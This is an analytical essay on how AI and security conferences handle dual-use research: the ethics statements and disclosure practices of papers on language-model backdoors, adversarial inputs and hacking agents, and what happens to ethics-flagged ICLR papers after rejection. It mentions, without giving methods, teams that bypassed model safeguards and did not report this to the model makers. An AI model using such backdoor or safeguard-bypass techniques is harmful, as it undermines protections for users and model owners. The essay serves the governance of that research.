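Papers on attacks are more common than papers on hacking agents at language technology conferences. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. Some described or countered inputs that fool a model. Others dealt with backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) or ways to recover private training data. The researchers estimate that the sample covers about 35% of the security papers at the field's main conferences.

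Of the 80 papers reviewed, 41 did not discuss ethics. Authors mentioned possible misuse in 37%, most often in papers on backdoors. Some claimed that their work carried no risk, especially when proposing a defense. But one team warned that attackers could study its defense to learn how to get around it.

None of the 80 papers contained a clear statement that the authors had used coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues partly attribute this to the models the authors attacked. Many experimented on models they had trained themselves or on older ones such as Google's BERT, which anyone can download. Telling Google about a weakness in BERT would do little for people who already have a copy. But some authors attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and did not mention disclosure either, though the models' owners could have acted on a warning.

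Lent and colleagues searched each paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact", so they probably missed few explicit statements, but some authors may have told a company without mentioning it in their paper.

The researchers also followed the links to authors' code. They classed 36% of the papers as functionally closed because the authors offered no code, the link was broken or the repository was empty. They think this falls short of good practice because defenders need working code to test their own systems. Happe and Cito, by contrast, count withholding code for security reasons as a safeguard, so an author who does this could score well in their audit but badly in the other.

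The disagreement arises partly because the papers differ in kind. Code that fools a text classifier in a laboratory is of little use to most criminals, while a hacking agent may work on real unpatched servers. The disagreement also means that auditors can't count safeguards until they decide whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

The precautions that Lent and colleagues praise mostly protect people during the experiment. One team planted invented personal details in its training data so its attack would not expose anyone's real information. Another avoided testing on systems that people were using. As with the hacking agents, these steps do not limit what a reader can do with the published method.

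### Security conferences and unprinted reasoning

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* covers a much larger sample, all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024. The researchers found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them (73%). None of the four conferences required papers to discuss ethics that year. The table combines the researchers' counts and gives percentages of each conference's papers.

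| Conference | Papers | Discuss ethics | Involve human subjects | Mention disclosing vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 68 (16%) | 118 (28%) |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 27 (10%) | 54 (20%) |
| CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 52 (16%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 6 (4%) | 33 (24%) |
| All four | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 116 (10%) | 257 (22%) |

The figure of 839 is less worrying than it sounds, because most of those papers contained theory, proofs, better system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and neither reported specific vulnerabilities nor studied people. A paper that proves a result about an encryption scheme may raise few ethical issues.

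Authors discussed ethics far more often when their research involved human subjects. They did so in 102 of 116 such papers (88%) and in 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). This probably explains much of the difference between the conferences, because the ones with more human-subjects papers also had more discussion of ethics. Researchers who study human subjects can draw on ethics boards, checklists and long practice, while researchers who build attack tools have much less to draw on.

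The study does not show how authors handled misuse, because its coders had no separate category for dual use. They recorded consent, confidentiality, legal compliance and the balancing of risks and benefits, which came up in 159 papers. They also did not report how many teams found a vulnerability and failed to disclose it, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from the 257 papers that mention disclosure.

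Several of the study's 24 interviewees had dropped projects on ethical grounds, decisions that audits of published papers miss. One described "things that we just simply don't do" because the team could find no acceptable method. Another had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do so ethically on a university network.

Authors also leave out much of their reasoning about risks when they do publish. The interviewees described discussing these risks with colleagues, lawyers and network operators in more depth than their papers show. The researchers suggest that authors lack the space and incentive to write up these discussions. However, the interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they may think about it more than most of their colleagues do.

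A missing ethics statement is therefore poor evidence that researchers took too little care, and including one can be just as uninformative. One interviewee said their group's introduction template always included an ethics section, and another warned that requiring one in every paper would turn it into boilerplate. A reviewer pointed out that readers can tell from a paper whether its authors addressed ethics in writing, but not whether they did the research ethically.

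*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) illustrates the problem with two ethics statements about the same paper, both written by its own authors. One discusses the specific harms the paper could cause, while the other briefly covers stock issues that have little to do with it. A conference that checked only for an ethics section would accept either.

### Whether rules produce safeguards

Happe and Cito's doubts about the 2026 security rules amount to a prediction that authors will document more harms but the gap will remain. There is good evidence for the first half. At NeurIPS, about 90% of accepted papers included a substantive statement when it was compulsory, compared with a third when it was optional.

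The second half remains untested because most of the 54 hacking-agent papers predate the rules. The gap arose largely among authors whom no conference had told to write about misuse, so it may reflect the field's habits but cannot show that the rules failed. Happe and Cito call their results a "pre-regulation baseline".

The NeurIPS studies cannot settle the question either. Ashurst et al. and Nanayakkara et al. analyzed only the statements, not the papers' code or models. If a team wrote its required statement in 2020, became worried and kept its model private, neither analysis would have recorded that decision.

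Asking authors for a specific action may have more effect than asking them for a discussion. In 2024, the calls for papers of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS included expectations for disclosing vulnerabilities, and the CCS call did not. Authors mentioned disclosure in 25% of papers at the first three conferences combined and in 16% at CCS. The rules may explain some of this difference, but CCS may also publish fewer papers about particular flaws. Security researchers have other reasons to disclose, such as cash rewards and public credit from software companies, and the practice is much older than these rules.

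One hacking-agent team found a new vulnerability and reported it to the vendor. But none of the nine hacking-agent teams that bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling the model's maker, and none of the 80 papers on language-model security clearly reported coordinated disclosure. Researchers seem to report flaws when their field has an established way to do so, and a practice for reporting new ways around a chatbot's safety training is only beginning to form.

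Requiring a discussion could still be worthwhile. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a main argument for compulsory ethics sections is that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors do not realize ethics applies to them. Twenty-three of the 54 hacking-agent papers did not mention dual use. If a section had been compulsory, those authors would at least have had to address the question, and reviewers could have challenged their answers. Interviewees in that study had mixed feelings about the requirement, though, and six said that some work, such as cryptography, needs no lengthy discussion. The researchers think a lack of guidance may have led some authors to write vague sections.

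USENIX Security is the best place to test this properly, because it made ethics sections compulsory for all papers in 2025. Researchers could apply Happe and Cito's public codebook to the conference's hacking papers from before and after the change. They would also need to check the code repositories, as Lent and colleagues did, to see whether authors had withheld working exploits or only written about the danger of releasing them.

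## What happens to flagged papers after rejection

When a conference rejects a flagged paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere, and usually nobody checks whether they have addressed the concern. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 such papers from ICLR to a later public version. In 370 of them (83%), the authors had not changed the methods or procedures at issue. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether ethics flags change research, but the researchers could not trace three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and they give no separate figures for dangerous-capability papers.

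### Following papers out of ICLR

Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR because its rejected papers are public. Of the 47,893 submissions they collected from 2021 through 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or coauthors before resubmitting it, so matching titles was not enough. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive words from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity and date, read the 601 best-matching pairs, and accepted 446 as two versions of the same project.

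For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five codes. Procedures include consent, oversight, access to data and the release of code or models. Methods include data, models, evaluations and experimental design. The table's last column gives an invented example for a paper on a hacking agent.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share | What it could mean for a hacking agent |
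|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% | The same paper with the same open code |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% | A new paragraph on misuse |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% | Restricted code and a new test of safeguards |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3% | Code for vetted researchers only |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1% | A new test of safeguards |

Authors changed the methods or procedures in 76 papers (17%), for example by adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent, removing identifying details or changing how they released data.

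The coding applies a strict standard to the text, so useful advice to defenders would count as rhetorical, although it might do some good. The coding could also miss a real precaution. If a team deleted working exploits from its public code without mentioning this in the paper, comparing the paper's two versions would show no change.

However, a change in the research may not be due to the flag, since the authors may have already planned it or made it for a different audience. Nishi and colleagues therefore treat a change as something one would expect if the flag had worked, but not as proof that it did. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

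### The papers that nobody traced

The 17% (76 of 446) applies only to the traced papers. Another 1,411 are unaccounted for. If *x* is the share of those papers whose projects changed, the share for all 1,857 is (76 + 1,411*x*) ÷ 1,857.

| Untraced projects that changed | All flagged projects that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 17%, as among the traced papers | 17% |
| Half | 42% |
| All | 80% |

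The data allow anything from 4% to 80%, though neither extreme is likely. The 17% figure may be too low for two reasons. A team that redesigned its project after a flag would probably also have rewritten the title and abstract, making the new version harder to find. A team that gave up the project because of the flag would have no new version to find. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect of flags for the second reason. Abandonment might be the largest effect that ethics review could have on a hazardous project.

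Authors also abandon papers for ordinary reasons, so flagged papers should be compared with rejected papers in general. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) examined 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected from 2017 to 2025 and found that 28.8% reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue. Nishi and colleagues traced 24% of their 1,857 flagged papers. If flags caused the whole difference, they would have led authors to abandon about 90 projects, or 5% of those flagged.

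That estimate is uncertain because Huang's figure may be too low. By Huang's own counts, at least 16,630 of the rejected papers, or two-thirds, had a record in Semantic Scholar, another index of research papers. An older study also found a higher share of rejected papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them (54%) seven years later.

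If about half of rejected papers normally reappear, either authors abandon flagged papers far more often than others, or Nishi and colleagues missed hundreds of later versions. The second explanation seems more likely. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 came from ICLR 2026, and papers flagged there had only a few months to appear elsewhere before the researchers searched for them.

### When no change is the right response

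Some flagged papers needed no changes. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about a third of the papers they assessed. If 35% of the flags on the 446 traced papers were also unfounded, and none of these led to a change, then 76 of about 290 papers with a real problem changed, or 26%. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that too many flags "might also hinder valuable research from moving forward", so a conference should not want every flag to alter a project.

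Many of the authors may also never have heard from an ethics reviewer. In 2023, ICLR sent only some of its flagged papers to the ethics committee. The rest received at most a ticked box and a comment from a technical reviewer. The resubmission study is therefore mainly about the effect of flags, which may be weaker than the effect of a full ethics review.

The sample excludes the 641 other flagged papers, most or all of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors had the strongest reason to make changes, because they had a realistic chance of acceptance.

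Results by type of concern would be more useful for judging dangerous-capability papers. ICLR's flags fall into six categories, but Nishi and colleagues do not report how many papers changed in each. They say their public repository contains the code for building the collection and finding resubmissions, but that code alone would not provide the breakdown.

The 17% could be too high or too low for hazardous papers. A team can delete names from a dataset without changing its project, but a hacking agent is dangerous because it does what its developers intended, so changing the method would mean doing different research. That would make the 17% too high. It could be too low because restricting the code takes little work and would count as a change in procedure.

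### Concessions during rebuttal

To find out why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. Authors seemed to have changed their research in 11 cases, already followed the relevant practice before the flag in 6, and made no apparent change in 8. The concerns were about harmful applications in 4 papers, privacy, security and safety in 6, and fairness or responsible research practice in 15.

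Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length during the rebuttal and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions were missing from later versions of their papers. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' loss of leverage, since a satisfied reviewer can raise a paper's score during the discussion but has no say over what the authors publish after a rejection. The researchers do not report how many of the 25 papers followed this pattern.

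Authors have an incentive to please reviewers. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ICLR in 2024 and 2025 accepted 56% to 58% of papers whose scores rose after rebuttal, compared with 8% to 12% of those whose scores stayed the same. An ethical concession probably improves a paper's chances by much less than this difference, because scores also rise when authors add experiments or clear up misunderstandings, and usually only one reviewer has raised the ethical concern. In at least one of the 25 cases, that reviewer had given the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5, so the authors mainly needed to persuade the others.

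At ICLR 2026, after someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, the conference froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the rebuttal. New area chairs then had to judge how the discussion would have ended. Authors who had already made concessions could not have expected this, and any score increases they had won no longer counted directly.

Broken promises are common in peer review generally. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) used language models to extract 84,739 promises from authors' replies at ICLR 2025 and compare them with the final papers. About 24% were unfulfilled. Of the unfulfilled promises, 16% were to add a discussion or statement of limitations, which could include the paper's effects on society, and 5% were to release code or data. The models were right only about three-quarters of the time, so these figures are rough.

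The ICLR sample contains 7,192 papers, almost twice as many as the conference accepted that year, so it probably includes many rejected ones. But Chen and Gurevych also examined accepted papers from EMNLP 2024 and found that 27% of promises were unfulfilled. Authors therefore drop promises after acceptance too, when reviewers have no more power over them than after a rejection. Ethical concessions may disappear for the same mundane reasons as promised experiments, such as a short deadline or a lack of space.

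### Three interviews

Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to talk about their papers, and three agreed to 30-minute interviews. The invitation did not suggest any reason why authors might revise a paper.

The first participant described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics. This participant thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers" and had seen reviewers repeat objections to text that was no longer in the paper. The third participant had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results largely unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

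The second participant accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but considered the main one "really about my presentation". The team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The participant called the revision "an editorial process", although it involved a good deal of new research. Authors may not always recognize how much a review has changed their work.

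Three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the 1,857 papers, and those who replied may have had stronger feelings about peer review than those who did not. None of the reported answers is about releasing an exploit or a dangerous model. But the interviews do suggest why a flag might fail, because all three participants saw peer review mainly as a hurdle to publication, and an author with that view will look for the smallest change that gets the paper accepted.

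### Lower acceptance rates for flagged papers

Flags might also keep papers out of a conference. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, about 68 of the 265 flagged papers would have been accepted, but only about 42 were.

The program chairs rejected one of the 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds. If flags kept any of the others out of the conference, they must have done so indirectly, by lowering reviewers' scores, influencing area chairs or discouraging authors. Authors withdrew flagged papers more often, but this does not explain the lower acceptance rate. Among papers that were not withdrawn, about 23% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with about 32% overall.

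The true gap is slightly larger than the published gap, because the overall acceptance rate includes papers that left the process before anyone could flag them. NeurIPS accepted 26.6% of the 8,765 papers still under review when authors first saw their reviews.

None of this shows that flags caused rejections. Reviewers flagged some papers because they already disliked them. A careless team may forget to ask for consent and also run poor experiments. At NeurIPS, an ethical problem can lower a paper's score even if nobody flags it.

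The gap appears to be smaller at ICLR. At most 641 of the 2,498 flagged papers were accepted, or 25.7%. Weighting the conference's yearly acceptance rates by the number of flags in each year gives an expected rate of about 30%. Nobody has explained why the gap is about four percentage points at ICLR and almost ten at NeurIPS.

### How to test whether flags affect decisions

ICLR's public reviews would allow a better comparison. Researchers could match each flagged paper with unflagged papers on a similar subject and with the same initial scores, excluding the score from the reviewer who raised the flag. If flagged papers still did worse, the flag would be a more plausible cause. But the ethical problem itself might still be responsible, since other reviewers could have noticed it during the discussion.

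The double reviews at NeurIPS in 2021 come closer to an experiment. In 39 cases, one of the two committees reviewing a paper flagged it and the other did not. Counting how often only the flagging committee rejected the paper would rule out differences between papers as an explanation for the rejections, although a committee with a harsh reviewer might be more likely both to flag a paper and to reject it.

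Beygelzimer and colleagues report only how many flags overlapped, and the sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of papers, so about nine of the 39 would have had conflicting decisions. If flags made no difference, chance would often split those nine 6 to 3, so a convincing split would have to be at least about 8 to 1.

A conference could collect such data every year. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) called for more research on the effects of ethics review and more experiments with the process. A conference could, for example, give a random half of flagged papers a full ethics review and the other half only the technical reviewer's comment, then compare the papers' next public versions. Papers with serious hazards would have to be exempt, because withholding expert advice from their authors would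 be hard to justify.

### Conditions that chairs can enforce

Program chairs have far more influence over a flagged paper they want to accept than over one they reject. They can make acceptance conditional on a change and check the final version before publishing it. At NeurIPS in 2021, every paper with an ethical condition was eventually accepted, as were nearly all of those at NAACL.

These papers are not a fair comparison group for the 446 resubmissions, because chairs impose conditions only when they see a serious problem that the authors can fix in a few weeks. NeurIPS also did not list the conditions, and some may have required only a better discussion of harm, which Nishi and colleagues would have coded as rhetorical.

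Still, setting a condition gives the chairs leverage. If researchers promise to remove working exploits from the appendix of a hacking-agent paper and the chairs make that a condition, someone has to check the appendix before the paper appears. Without a condition, the promise depends on the researchers' memory and good faith.

Chen and Gurevych suggest a cheaper check for ordinary promises. A language model would list everything the authors promised during review, and the authors would go through the list when submitting the final version. Chen and Gurevych estimate the cost at under three cents per paper. Because the models make mistakes, authors could answer that a promise no longer applied or that the tool had misread them. For the few papers with a security hazard, an area chair could easily check the relevant promise by hand.

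Both methods work only for accepted papers. Once a conference has rejected a paper, it has nothing left to withhold.

### Carrying flags to the next conference

A team that resubmits a flagged paper unchanged has a good chance of avoiding a second flag. In the NeurIPS experiment, each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the other had flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that a paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. Resubmitting the same paper until it reaches a more favorable committee is therefore a workable strategy, especially since it takes little effort.

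Nishi and colleagues would require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would name the category of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern from scratch. The new technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or the conference it came from.

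There is a good reason to keep a rejection secret, since knowing about it can bias later reviewers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized trial in which 133 inexperienced reviewers assessed 19 machine learning papers. Reviewers who were told that the paper they were assessing had been rejected elsewhere scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30), which could easily be enough to get a borderline paper rejected. The trial did not include senior reviewers, who may be less susceptible, but conferences rely heavily on junior ones.

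Authors know about this bias. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences. Of the authors, 28% said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers. More than half of the respondents who explained why mentioned bias against resubmissions. A disclosure rule that leaked could drive authors away from the conferences that adopted it, and those with hazardous papers might leave first.

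An earlier rejection is also weak evidence that a paper is bad. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that papers already online for more than three months when submitted to ICLR had higher scores and acceptance rates than newer submissions. Many of these older papers had probably been rejected elsewhere.

The secret would be hard to keep at a conference like NeurIPS, where ethics reviewers join the discussion of a paper. If a paper received an ethics review when none of its current reviewers had flagged it, the area chair might well guess why. The organizers could hold the ethics review back until the technical scores were final, but the authors would then have less time to respond.

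Another problem with the proposal is that authors would have to report mistaken flags, such as when the original reviewer had ticked the box over a badly presented table. Carrying over only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed would be fairer and would reduce the work for the next conference, but it would exclude most flags from conferences that send only a few papers to their ethics committees.

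Conferences have tried broader disclosure rules, as Stelmakh and colleagues describe. In 2020, NeurIPS required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, required them to put the old reviews at the front of the submission. EMNLP made disclosure voluntary in 2019 and showed the information only to senior committee members. ICFP, a programming conference, dropped its option to upload old reviews because no authors had used it the year before. Authors probably wouldn't use a voluntary system for ethics flags either.

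A compulsory disclosure rule would be easiest to enforce for papers rejected by ICLR, whose reviews anyone can look up. For papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML, the next conference would have to trust the authors or arrange to exchange records with the earlier one. Authors who post a hacking tool on arXiv after a rejection, without submitting it anywhere else, would have no conference to disclose the flag to.

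### Reviewing projects earlier

The second proposal is for conferences to require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data and experiments. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a comparable scheme that assessed 41 research proposals in its first year. Dual use was among the issues its panel raised most often. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

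The 58% comes from researchers' own accounts, and a small influence on a design may not be visible in a finished paper, so the figure is not comparable with the 17% for resubmissions. But advice plausibly has more effect before anyone has spent a year on the experiments.

The obstacle is the number of reviewers needed. If every team behind ICLR's 19,525 submissions in 2026 had sent in a plan, and each volunteer had read five, the conference would have needed about 3,900 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS had 641 in 2025. Authors would also have to commit to a conference months in advance and show unfinished ideas to possible competitors.

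Limiting early review to projects with an obvious hazard would be more practical. A team building a hacking agent knows the hazard from the start and could agree with a reviewer on what to test and release. But a team working on a general-purpose agent may not find out how well the agent hacks until the experiments are over, so early review would miss some important cases.

The third proposal, matching reviewers to papers by field, requires the least of authors. Two of the three interviews give it some support, but no conference has tested whether it leads authors to make more changes. A security researcher who asks a team to withhold its exploits can at least explain which ones an attacker could not rebuild from the text.
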